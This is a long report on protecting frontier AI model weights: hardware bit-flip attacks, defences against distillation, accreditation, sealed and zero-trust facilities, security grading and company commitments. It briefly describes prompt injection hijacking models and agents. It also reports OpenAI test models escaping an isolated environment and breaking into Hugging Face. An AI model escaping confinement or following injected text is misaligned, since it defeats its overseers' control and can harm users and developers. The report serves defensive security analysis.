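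Researchers at the University of Toronto developed GPUHammer on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out. They produced eight bit flips. One flip in the right place reduced an image recognition model's accuracy from about 80 percent to 0.1 percent. A single flip can do this much damage because some bits set a number's scale. In the common 16-bit format, changing the highest of these bits from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, which can overwhelm everything else in the calculation.

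GPUHammer corrupts weights without stealing anything, and the operator can repair the damage by reloading them from a sound copy. A subtler fault could be harder to notice than a model that stops working, but the attacker would need much more control over which bit flips. The attack could also threaten secrecy if it changed the tables that record which memory each program may use. Google researchers did this on ordinary computers in 2015 and gained full control of them.

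The main defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair a single flipped bit. NVIDIA recommends switching it on, although on the A6000 this slows machine learning by up to 10 percent and uses about 6 percent of the memory. Newer data centre accelerators, such as the H100, have error correction built into their memory chips. A company should still record corrected errors, because a sudden increase could mean an attack or a failing chip.

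Banerjee and colleagues warn that an attacker may not need to rent space on the target's machine. In their example, a malicious prompt triggers a bug that makes a software library read memory repeatedly, which alters nearby weights. Even if nobody has carried out the whole chain, the possibility means that defenders still need error correction on machines with no other tenants.

### What each defence costs honest users

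Most of these defences restrict features that honest customers also use. The table compares the main ones.

| Defence | What it makes harder | Cost to honest users | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding probabilities and logit bias | Recovering the last layer and the width | Less control over outputs and no direct measure of the model's confidence | The text of the answers is enough for imitation |
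| Rate limits | Large numbers of queries from one account | Delays for heavy users | Operators can use many accounts |
| Identity checks | Creating fraudulent accounts | Loss of privacy, delay, exclusion of people who cannot prove who they are | Resellers can pass on access |
| Hiding the model's reasoning | Training an imitation to reason | Users cannot check how the model reached an answer | Attackers can ask for the reasoning in other ways |
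| Altering answers to suspected imitators | Training on reliable answers | Worse answers for anyone wrongly suspected | The provider has to identify imitators correctly |
| Dedicated machines | Leaks and faults between tenants | Higher prices | Imitation needs no shared machine |

Withholding token probabilities is the best tradeoff for protecting exact weights, because most customers only read the text. It most affects researchers and developers who use probabilities to judge how certain a model is. Providers could preserve much of that value by returning probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens and never combining them with logit bias.

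Rate limits work poorly against the campaigns that Anthropic described. If the company had capped each account at 10 exchanges a day, Alibaba's alleged operation would have needed about 64,000 accounts instead of 25,000 to maintain its volume, and the cap would have been too low for many honest customers. Looking for similar activity across many accounts is more promising and inconveniences fewer people, but it requires the company to analyse what its customers write.

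Identity checks make each extra account harder to obtain. Anthropic has strengthened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories that operators of fraudulent accounts had exploited most often. Students and small research groups therefore bear much of the inconvenience. A single reselling network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the imitators' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

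Hiding a model's reasoning keeps the most valuable training material from rivals, if DeepSeek's experiment is a guide. Anthropic says DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to an answer. The result may differ from the model's actual reasoning but still be useful for training. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distilling a rival cheaper. Companies should therefore treat stored reasoning as sensitive data, even when customers cannot read it.

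The three US agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected imitators, without telling them. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and never know. Even an accurate detector could wrongly flag many honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector flags 90 percent of the fraudulent accounts and 0.5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 50,000 honest ones. Asking suspected customers for proof of identity would do less harm, because honest ones could correct the mistake.

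RAND's SL3 requires the developer to keep the weights on dedicated machines that run no other organisation's programs. This prevents another organisation's program from reading data left in memory or causing faults, and ordinary customers notice only the price. Customers still share the model, including its prompt cache, so the provider has to keep their data separate in software.

A customer with very sensitive data could rent a whole machine to avoid sharing the model too. At the invented company, each of the 240 serving machines produces about 4,200 tokens a second. A customer who needs 100 tokens a second would use about 2.4 percent of one machine but pay for all of it, roughly 42 times the capacity used. A hospital or government department might accept that price, but separate caches, padded traffic and memory that the operator clears between jobs would suit most customers better.

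## Where the model of a bounded, accredited environment fails

Governments protect their most sensitive computers through accreditation, which lets others rely on an official's approval of a room or system instead of checking it themselves. This works as long as the system still resembles the one the official approved. The table lists six assumptions behind accreditation and what a commercial AI service does instead.

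| Assumption | Government practice | What a commercial AI service does |
|---|---|---|
| The perimeter is fixed | An official approves a particular room or a listed set of machines | Spreads work over several sites and adds or drops machines as demand changes |
| One organisation controls everything inside | One official accepts the risk, and written agreements cover links to other organisations | Often runs one company's model on a second company's machines to process a third party's data |
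| Users are known and few | Each user has a clearance, a need for the information and a named account | Accepts millions of customers, some under false names |
| What leaves can be reviewed | A person or an approved filter checks material before it moves to a less protected network | Sends out far more text than people could read |
| The configuration changes slowly | The official approves a recorded configuration and reviews significant changes | Replaces parts daily and updates software often |
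| Those who act inside are vetted people | Staff hold clearances and escort visitors | Lets AI agents write code, run it and use tools |

Governments have already relaxed several of these assumptions for ordinary cloud services, which also have many users and frequent updates. Relaxing them has worse consequences for a frontier model, because a single failure can permanently release the entire weights file.

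Companies also have no complete standard to follow. Guo and Tomlinson say that no established standards exist specifically for AI data centre security, and their own draft leaves the site perimeter, building, supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. A company could therefore meet the draft without checking its perimeter or its staff, so a customer told that a data centre meets it should ask about both.

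### Several sites and several owners

Developers train one model across several data centres when a single site cannot supply enough power, cooling or space. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which links its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together almost in real time. They warn that such connections expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where an attacker could intercept the traffic or secretly relay and alter it.

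Encryption protects the traffic on these links but doesn't reduce its volume. During training, each site calculates a change to every weight, and the sites then combine their results. A full set of changes contains one number for each parameter, so it is about as large as the model. For the invented company's model, with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, each site would send 2 TB per exchange. If the sites exchanged changes every 30 seconds, each would send about 533 gigabits a second, or 5,800 TB a day. An egress limit low enough to stop a thief from taking 2 TB would also block this traffic. Some training methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, which greatly reduces the traffic, but each exchange can still be as large as the weights.

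Serving customers from several sites is much easier to protect. Each site needs one delivery of weights per release and afterwards sends out only answers and logs. The company can therefore give each site its own boundary, approval and egress limit, and treat the cables between sites as untrusted.

Thiergart and colleagues require the Weight Enclave to stay in one facility. They are unsure whether encryption can secure long-distance links against the most capable states. They also have not settled how to provide backups for encryption devices that "fail closed", meaning that they block all traffic when they break. A company might be tempted to let traffic bypass a broken device to keep its sites connected.

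The second assumption fails because the organisations involved in serving a model do not fully trust one another. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Customers want their data kept private, the model's owner wants to protect its weights and algorithms, and the data centre's operator has to guard against malicious programs from its tenants. A technical paper from Anthropic describes the same three roles: the owners of the model and the data each want secrecy without having to trust the other two parties, and the operator wants to be able to assure them that it cannot see the model or the data.

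These aims can conflict. An operator that cannot see inside a protected area cannot search it for malicious code. No single official can accept the risk for the whole arrangement either, because none of the three organisations can inspect all of it.

Attestation can replace some of the missing trust. In a system NVIDIA documents, ordinary orchestration software still decides where to run a program, but each group of containers runs inside its own small confidential virtual machine and can read the weights only after passing attestation. A developer can then send its model to hardware a customer controls, without seeing the customer's questions or the model's answers.

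Confidential inference still requires everyone to trust the chip maker and whoever can physically reach the machine. Irregular, a security company that worked on confidential inference with Anthropic, therefore claims too much when it says such systems enable cloud services in which no party needs to trust another with its confidential information. Anthropic more narrowly calls confidential inference one component of its effort to secure its weights.

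The company also needs a written list of who operates each control and who checks it. For the invented company, the list would have to cover three providers, and it might show that each runs its own management network, which nobody outside that provider has ever tested.

### Unknown customers and unread answers

A public AI service cannot check its customers as thoroughly as a government checks the users of a secret system, so it has to keep them outside the security boundary. A customer who can only send and receive text has no account on any machine that holds weights. Signing up under a false name makes it easier to imitate the model but does little to help a thief reach the weights.

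But the customer's text still crosses the boundary. Guo and Tomlinson note that prompts tend to be longer and more general than requests to ordinary software, and that the usual checks on which records and functions a user may access are often inadequate for AI services. In an attack called *prompt injection*, hostile text leads a model to ignore its original instructions. If the model can search files, it might then reveal another customer's data. The service can limit the harm by running each search with the customer's permissions, so that the model can fetch only what the customer could have opened directly.

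Thiergart and colleagues want stronger protection for the SL5 network. All outside data would stay in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people would review what the screening flags. They acknowledge in the draft that current detection methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A commercial service could screen prompts automatically, but it could not hold many of them for human review, because customers expect answers within seconds.

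Having people review everything that leaves is even less realistic. The hypothetical company sends out one million tokens a second. At a normal reading speed of five tokens a second, keeping up would take about 200,000 people reading at all times, or about 840,000 employees working 40-hour weeks.

Reading a small random sample of answers is feasible and can still detect a large theft. If the average answer has 500 tokens and takes up about 1 kilobyte, the service sends 2,000 answers a second. A sample of one in a million would be about 170 answers a day, which one person could read. A thief who wanted to smuggle out 100 GB by replacing answers with stolen data would have to alter at least 100 million answers, and about 100 of those would end up in the sample.

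A person might not notice data hidden in fluent text, so the company should also recompute the sampled answers to check that the model produced them. Sampling offers almost no protection against the theft of a key, because a key fits in a single answer. That is another reason to keep keys off the serving machines wherever possible.

### Constant change

If a company updates its serving software every week, an annual audit describes the software that was running in only one week of the year. Guo and Tomlinson likewise criticize traditional audits for relying on snapshots when AI systems change through frequent model updates and distributed storage. They call for automatic, real-time logs wherever the system handles data, and records of who has held the data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights.

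The official who accredits such a system could approve a set of rules for changing it, rather than a single fixed configuration. The rules might allow staff to replace a failed accelerator with a tested spare, or install signed software that has passed certain tests. Automated checks would confirm that each change followed the rules. The official would still have to decide separately on any new site, cloud provider or route for data to leave the system.

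The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises model providers to have an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. Providers should define "significant" in advance, because staff about to release a product have a reason to call any change minor.

Guo and Tomlinson also want a person to give final approval for critical actions, such as deploying a new model. This would help prevent a company from accidentally releasing the wrong version.

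Continuous checking has technical limits too. The Foundation for American Innovation says monitoring tools used on ordinary corporate networks may not work at the data rates of AI systems. Traditional defences inspect traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between machines inside it. The direct links between accelerators have no points where a security tool could inspect or block traffic.

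A machine can start to behave differently even if its configuration hasn't changed. Guo and Tomlinson describe *silent data corruption*, in which a defective chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. Many such chips pass the manufacturer's tests. A company that recomputes answers to detect theft would therefore also find wrong answers caused by faulty hardware, so it needs to test the machine before it accuses anyone.

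### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses its own steps towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out. Guo and Tomlinson count agents as insiders because they act autonomously within the system. The main use case in the SL5 draft is a company that has almost fully automated its AI research. Models would write and run the company's experiments, so most of the activity inside the strictest published boundary might come from models rather than vetted people.

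A company cannot vet an agent as it vets an employee. An agent has no employment history or referees, and the company can change the agent's behaviour overnight by updating the model. A company can test a model before giving it access, but tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. An outsider can also use prompt injection to take control of an agent that reads web pages or customers' documents, even if the agent behaved well in every test.

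Agents also weaken the two-person rule. Suppose each of two human reviewers would wrongly approve a harmful change 2 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both would approve it only 0.04 percent of the time. Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake when they read the same text, so adding a second copy could leave the error rate close to 2 percent. At least one of the two approvals for a sensitive action should therefore come from a person.

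Restricting what an agent can do is more reliable than trying to establish its good character. Each agent needs permissions that expire when its task ends and its own identity, so that the logs show which agent acted. The SL5 draft already confines experiments run by models to areas outside the Weight Enclaves. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left what the company had called "a highly isolated environment" and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*.

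A company should therefore test an agent's confinement as it would test the outer boundary, by trying to get data out. It should repeat the test with each more capable model, because that model may be able to escape an environment that confined the previous one.

### When a company accredits itself

Accreditation also depends on who makes the decision. Under the US government's rules for secret facilities, the site security manager makes sure that the work meets the requirements and reports any departures to a separate accrediting official. Thiergart and colleagues let the company's chief security officer or its site security manager accredit the site instead, so at some companies the same person could supervise a site's construction and accredit it.

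Self-accreditation lets a company use its own staff, who know the system best, and start immediately without a government contract. But the company loses an outside official who can refuse approval without risking their own job or bonus, and who has seen the same mistakes at other sites. That official may also know about attacks that governments have not made public.

The draft lists as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Its contributors included a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency and security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, so some companies would be certifying themselves against a standard that their own staff helped to write.

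IAPS points out that a breach harms national security and competitors as well as the company itself, so private companies are likely to spend too little on security. This could affect accreditation. Suppose an inspection finds a weakness whose repair would delay a product and cost the company $300 million, but would reduce the chance of a theft by two percentage points.

| Who bears the loss | Loss from a theft | Expected saving from the repair | Is a $300 million repair worthwhile? |
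|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $5 billion | $100 million | No |
| The company and everyone else | $25 billion | $500 million | Yes |

A chief security officer who considers only the company's interests could honestly approve the site without the repair, but an accreditor who represents the public would refuse.

Government accreditation is not fully independent either, since intelligence agencies appoint the officials who accredit their facilities. But other agencies may use an accredited room for their own secrets, which gives them a reason to object if the standard slips. AI companies have no similar arrangement. They could create one by letting a competitor's security staff inspect their sites, but they would be reluctant to show a rival how they train their models.

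Several US government bodies have relevant experience. The programme for the July workshop at NIST lists speakers or session chairs from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which issued ICD 705, and from the military's supercomputing programme. It also lists staff from the Department of Energy and from NIST's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This does not mean that any agency has offered to accredit private data centres. An agency normally accredits facilities that handle government secrets, so it would probably need a contract or new legal authority to assess a company that holds only its own secrets.

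Private assessors could start sooner. In FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, the cloud provider pays an independent firm to test the service, but a government official decides whether to accept the result. AI companies could also separate testing from the decision to accept the result. The Cloud Security Alliance asks companies to verify assessors' qualifications and independence. CREST, which certifies cybersecurity firms, now has a standard for firms that test AI systems (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). The standard covers applications, products and business processes, so a certified firm may have no experience of inspecting walls, chips or vetting records.

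Until a government body takes on the role, a company can recover some independence by dividing the work. An outside team should test the site and send its full findings to the board. The official who decides should not report to anyone responsible for launching products, and should record in writing any weakness the company chooses to accept.

### Rebuilding the boundary with sealed facilities

One response to the failed assumptions is to build a facility where they hold again. General-purpose data centres have flexible software, fast networks and large staffs because their operators want to run many kinds of work. A facility that runs only one finished model can do without most of these, which leaves less to defend.

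*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) explains how to design such a facility. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young used a safety engineering method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They started from the facility's goals and the losses it must prevent, rather than from a list of threats. They then drew a generic design, removed every unnecessary step and feature, and specified how each remaining part must behave. The table lists their decisions. Its last column is an interpretation that does not come from their slides.

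| Topic | Decision | Assumption it helps restore |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The system tolerates delays and runs intermittently | What leaves can be reviewed |
| Software and connections | Fixed software and no networking | The configuration changes slowly |
| Design approach | Custom and built for one purpose | One organisation controls everything inside |
| Flow of materials | Restricted physical inputs | The perimeter is fixed |
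| People | As few on site as possible | Those who act inside are vetted people |

Comer and Young conclude that starting with a general-purpose data centre and adding controls has "limited upside". Every control has to work around features the facility may not need, and the controls themselves contain software that can fail.

The secure inference data centre that RAND proposed in August 2026 follows similar principles, with strict partitions and one-way data diodes. A typical diode is an optical link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so even an attacker who controls the software on both sides cannot send data backwards. An inference facility needs at least one path in for queries and another out for answers. An intruder could not remove weights through the inbound diode or send commands through the outbound one.

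RAND also wants formal proofs for the most important components and for the protocols the separate parts use to communicate. A formal proof covers every input that the mathematical description allows, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple designs, which is another reason to remove unnecessary features.

Others recommend isolation to protect users' data. In the MIT report *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for AI systems with no outside connection, citing concerns about security, privacy and data sovereignty (control over where data is and whose laws apply to it). A military planner may care more about keeping questions to the model secret than about protecting the developer's weights, but a sealed facility can help with both.

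A diode controls only the direction of data. An attacker who controlled the serving machines could still send weights out with the answers, so the outbound link also needs a limit on how much data can leave. When someone discovers a flaw in the fixed software, staff have to bring in an approved update by hand. No formal proof can show that the manufacturer built the hardware as designed, or that an employee is loyal.

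RAND accepts that the restrictions on software, connections and access limit how widely its design can be used, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the case for the facilities is still based on engineering analysis rather than experience with a working one.

### Verifying every request and machine

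The opposite response is a *zero trust* system, which trusts nothing merely because it is inside the boundary. Engineers assume that an attacker is already inside, and every user, device and program has to prove its identity and permissions repeatedly. Guo and Tomlinson recommend this for AI data centres because firewalls and similar barriers often fail against insiders, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks.

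When a customer sends a question, the gateway checks the customer's credential, then proves its own identity to the inference server. The server accepts only requests to generate text, and only from that gateway. Before loading the model, the server had to prove to the key service that it was an approved machine running approved software. If an attacker takes over the gateway, the server will still refuse to send it the weights file. If an attacker connects a new machine to the internal network, the other machines will reject its requests because it has no valid identity.

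A commercial service can use this method across several sites and cloud providers, because the checks do not depend on a machine's location. The method also works when servers change often, because a replacement server can prove its identity within seconds instead of waiting for the next inspection. A 2026 NIST draft combines confidential computing with machine identity management to protect the data that AI programs use in the cloud.

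Zero trust also lets a service stay useful. A sealed facility protects a model partly by keeping most people away from it, but a company that sells a model's outputs to millions of customers cannot do that.

Zero trust does not stop an attacker who controls the inference server from reading the weights, because the server already has them in readable form and the attacker needs no permission from any other machine. Guo and Tomlinson's claim that zero trust prevents an attacker from accessing or stealing a model even if one component is compromised is therefore true of the gateway but not of the inference server. If the inference server is compromised, the company depends on confidential computing to prevent the host from reading the weights and on egress limits to prevent them from being copied out.

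There is also a limit to how finely a company can divide its checks. Accelerators that share a large model exchange data too constantly to authorise each transfer, so they have to verify one another at the start and then communicate freely. In practice, the group becomes a small trusted zone with its own boundary. Zero trust reduces the area that a company has to trust from a building to perhaps a rack, but that rack still needs physical protection.

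### Which workloads suit each approach

The table matches common workloads to the two approaches. Its judgements follow from the six assumptions, except for RAND's recommendations for national security and emergency response.

| Workload | Better approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of secret intelligence | Sealed facility | Users are few and vetted, and many tasks can wait |
| Emergency planning and response | Sealed facility, if it can answer quickly enough | The model must resist manipulation during a crisis |
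| Automated AI research inside a company | Sealed network with zero trust inside it | Outputs can be small, but agents do much of the work |
| Public chat and coding services | Zero trust | Customers are numerous and unknown, and software changes often |
| Processing hospital or bank records | Zero trust with confidential computing | The customer, model owner and operator want protection from one another |
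| Training one model across distant sites | Neither fully | The sites exchange as much data as a theft would |

In emergency response, a system that tolerates delays and runs intermittently, as Comer and Young propose, would be better suited to preparing evacuation plans than to directing ambulances. For urgent work, operators would need terminals inside the facility or a link they could rely on throughout the emergency.

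A developer can use both approaches, but it has to choose one for each model, not for each customer. If the invented company put one copy of its model in a sealed facility for a government and kept 240 copies on public serving machines, a thief would attack the public service. The sealed copy would still protect the government's questions and make it harder to tamper with the answers. But it would keep the weights secret only if the company served the public with a different, less capable model.

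## Judging whether the protection is good enough

An assessor should grade each class of attack surface separately before grading the whole system, because strong software can hide weak vetting in a single overall grade. The work has four steps:

1. Fix the grade of attacker that the system has to stop.
2. Grade each of the five classes, judging it by the least protected copy of the weights.
3. Look for attack paths that pass through more than one class.
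4. Ask what evidence supports each grade.

The assessor should choose the attacker first, based on what a thief would gain. An assessor who has already seen the defences may be tempted to choose an attacker those defences can stop. The top cyber powers can mount so many OC4 operations that the developer of one of the world's best models is probably among their targets, so that developer needs at least SL4. A company whose model is no better than those anyone can download could reasonably plan for less.

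Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also ties the level of protection to what the model can do. It recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists in chemical or biological weapons, or automate the work of large research teams. For models that could only help people with basic training make known weapons, it calls for precautions against opportunistic theft.

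### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | Which attacks the company planned for | Whether anyone built the controls or still uses them |
| Configuration checks | The settings of listed machines on the day of the check | Anything about machines missing from the inventory, or whether the settings would stop a skilled attacker |
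| Penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in | That an attack path exists | That no attack path exists |
| Physical inspection | The state of walls, locks and cables, and visible changes to hardware | A hidden change inside a chip, or what guards do when no inspector is there |
| Incident records | Attacks that someone noticed | Attacks that nobody noticed |

The stronger the attacker, the less a company can conclude from a penetration test that found nothing. Five testers working for four weeks put in 20 person-weeks. An OC4 operation with 100 people working for a year can put in 5,200, or 260 times as much. The testers also have to obey the law, so they will not bribe staff, threaten anyone's family or alter a server at the factory.

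Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a much harder test. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems using unpublished software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. Passing would still leave some doubt, because if the agencies had a one in four chance of success each time, a company would survive all four exercises in a year about 32 percent of the time.

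A case at Anthropic shows that incident records can miss ongoing misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, but did not obtain the weights. The route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic's records would have shown no incident until an outside tip arrived in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

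Anthropic also wrote that an earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A configuration check that covered only the systems in that report would have missed those platforms too.

An assessor should record the evidence next to each grade. "SL3, from design documents only" gives the reader much less assurance than "SL3, after inspection and two penetration tests".

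### Five grades for an invented company

Suppose the invented company has consolidated its copies of the weights and moved its serving machines into its own hall. An assessor gives it these grades:

| Class | Grade | Main reason | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | SL4 | Hardware egress limits, restricted interfaces, a 24-hour wait before sensitive code changes | Configuration checks and a penetration test |
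| Physical | SL3 | Guarded hall, several checks on every repair visit | Inspection during the day |
| Emissions | SL3 | Machines far from the fence, filtered power | Design documents |
| Indirect | SL3 | Dedicated machines, separate caches, no token probabilities in answers | Configuration checks |
| Personnel | SL2 | Background checks at hiring, but little monitoring afterwards | Vetting records |

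The company's whole system is at most SL2, even though these grades average 3. An SL3 system should stop a criminal gang, but a gang could bribe an engineer instead of attacking the SL4 software, and the personnel controls would probably not prevent it. Improving the software to SL5 would not change the system's grade.

The overall grade can also be lower than the lowest class grade, so a company with SL3 in every class might not deserve SL3 overall. This is because an attacker may get several chances. RAND gives no figure for "likely", but if each class would stop a given attacker 90 percent of the time, and he can try all five without getting caught, all five will hold only 59 percent of the time.

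Attack paths that combine classes are more dangerous, and this company has one. When a technician comes to repair a server, a manager approves the order, an escort watches the work and a third person counts the old drives. If each check misses a stolen drive one time in ten, independently of the others, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But on the night shift one supervisor does all three jobs, so an attacker who recruits that supervisor defeats every check.

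The assessor cannot see this from the separate grades. When grading personnel, the assessor concentrated on engineers who can copy the weights, and judged that none would do it for the $10,000 an OC2 attacker can spend. The supervisor has no account on any machine that holds weights, so the assessor gave him little attention. When grading the physical surface, the assessor assumed the supervisor was honest. If the supervisor would look away for $10,000, and a drive holds the weights in usable form, the company cannot count on stopping an OC2 attacker and is therefore at SL1.

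The company can close this path cheaply by giving the three jobs to three different people and keeping decryption keys off the drives. That would return it to SL2. To reach SL3, it would need to vet and monitor everyone with access better, then search again for combined paths.

### The SL3 standard as a checklist

RAND's 2026 standard for SL3 has 262 controls, which give assessors something more definite to check. If every control applied to every storage location, the invented company would have needed 5,764 checks at its original 22 locations and would need 1,048 at the four that remain after consolidation.

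A company with 260 of the 262 controls has completed more than 99 percent of the list, but the two it lacks may be the ones needed to stop an attack. Anthropic writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that security depends on the weakest link. Yet its goal is to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. An assessor should ask which improvements the company expects to leave out, and whether any of them lie on the same attack path.

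Full compliance would still not show that a company can withstand a state.

### The ratings reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, and Reuters could not verify the report. newmoney's article *Financial Times* notes that the rating assesses how well the systems would resist an attack and is not a finding that anyone has stolen weights.

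In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta cites two former officials who spoke on the record. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, has studied both companies' practices and said that neither fully meets SL3. She is now research director at IAPS, which campaigns for stronger AI security. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

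OpenAI said that protecting its models is a core priority and that it uses several layers of defence, including AI, according to Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*. Anthropic said that it has invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem requires cooperation between companies and governments.

Unlike Gupta and Politis, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to the company's internal systems. If so, the reviewers could have used public documents, interviews and known incidents, but not configuration checks or inspections. Such evidence can reveal a serious weakness but can't establish whether a company is exactly at SL3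 or just below it.

Anthropic's own statements support the more important conclusion that it is not ready for state attackers. Gupta reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, called its protections insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods, and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Faisal says Anthropic described both groups in the report as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. RAND includes insiders in OC3, so excluding sophisticated insiders would be consistent with a grade just below SL3. An earlier analysis, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also placed the frontier companies at roughly SL3.

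The National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. Adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A spy who recorded an encrypted transfer of weights between two data centres might eventually decrypt it, although the model could be obsolete by then. Any grade that relies on encryption therefore needs a date and a plan for replacing the encryption.

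### What three companies promise

Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the standard it activated in 2025. For the same models, it recommends roughly SL4 across the industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace. Some of its further commitments apply only if competitors do the same.

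The gap is largest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends controls that would restrain even malicious insiders with the highest access, including a company's chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to keep central records of all critical development work, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and complete some ambitious security research projects. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. Anthropic likewise describes its roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

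One of the research projects built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, which could expose stolen data hidden in the answers. Another tested how people would work on isolated networks. Anthropic said in October that it had focused on measuring lost productivity and had not built physical controls to match. That month it also added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own.

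Nevo describes the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties, and recommended SL3 and SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research.

According to Nevo, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Its framework listed types of control, such as access management and outside security audits, but did not specify which attackers the controls had to stop.

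| Company | Promise | Attackers and classes covered | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Maintain ASL-3 or better, and complete most of a list of improvements by July 2027 | Most attackers; software, insiders and, since October, data centre buildings | No promise of SL4, and no goal for emissions in the public summary |
| OpenAI (2025) | Controls it considers sufficient for dangerous models | No grade of attacker; mostly software and staff access | No measurable level |
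| Google DeepMind (2025) | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | The attackers and classes in RAND's levels | Gangs and insiders, for models that need only SL2 |

Anthropic took further steps in autumn 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, began replacing outside software components with its own, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the protection of the weights. These steps took money and time, which shows that the company takes the problem seriously but not what grade it has reached. The number of issues fixed is particularly hard to interpret, since a thorough search and badly written software would both produce a large number.

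### Outside audits and the law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes and transfers. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A company that discovered a theft before anyone used the stolen model might not have to report it under that rule.

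In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader rule that would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This rule makes more sense because copied weights cannot be recalled, and the government would learn of the loss while it could still prepare for the consequences.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not specify which grade of attacker they must protect against. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a company to hire an outside auditor to grade the protection of its weights.

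Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States go further, with legislation that includes risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and that regulators could stop them if the risk was unacceptable. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists protecting weights and secret algorithms among his other proposals.

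Anthropic already has outside evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and says they have "employee-like access" to its models. That access doesn't by itself let them inspect a server hall, examine a chip or read vetting records. Anthropic announced in April that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its public mission, can also request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. A useful audit of weight security would need the same independence and permission to examine all five classes.

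### The case for SL5 and the objections

Nevo argues that the United States should have the option of SL5 even if it does not use it immediately. He writes that if national security suddenly depended on protecting a model from another state, the country would still need years to develop the ability. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option by 2028 or 2029.

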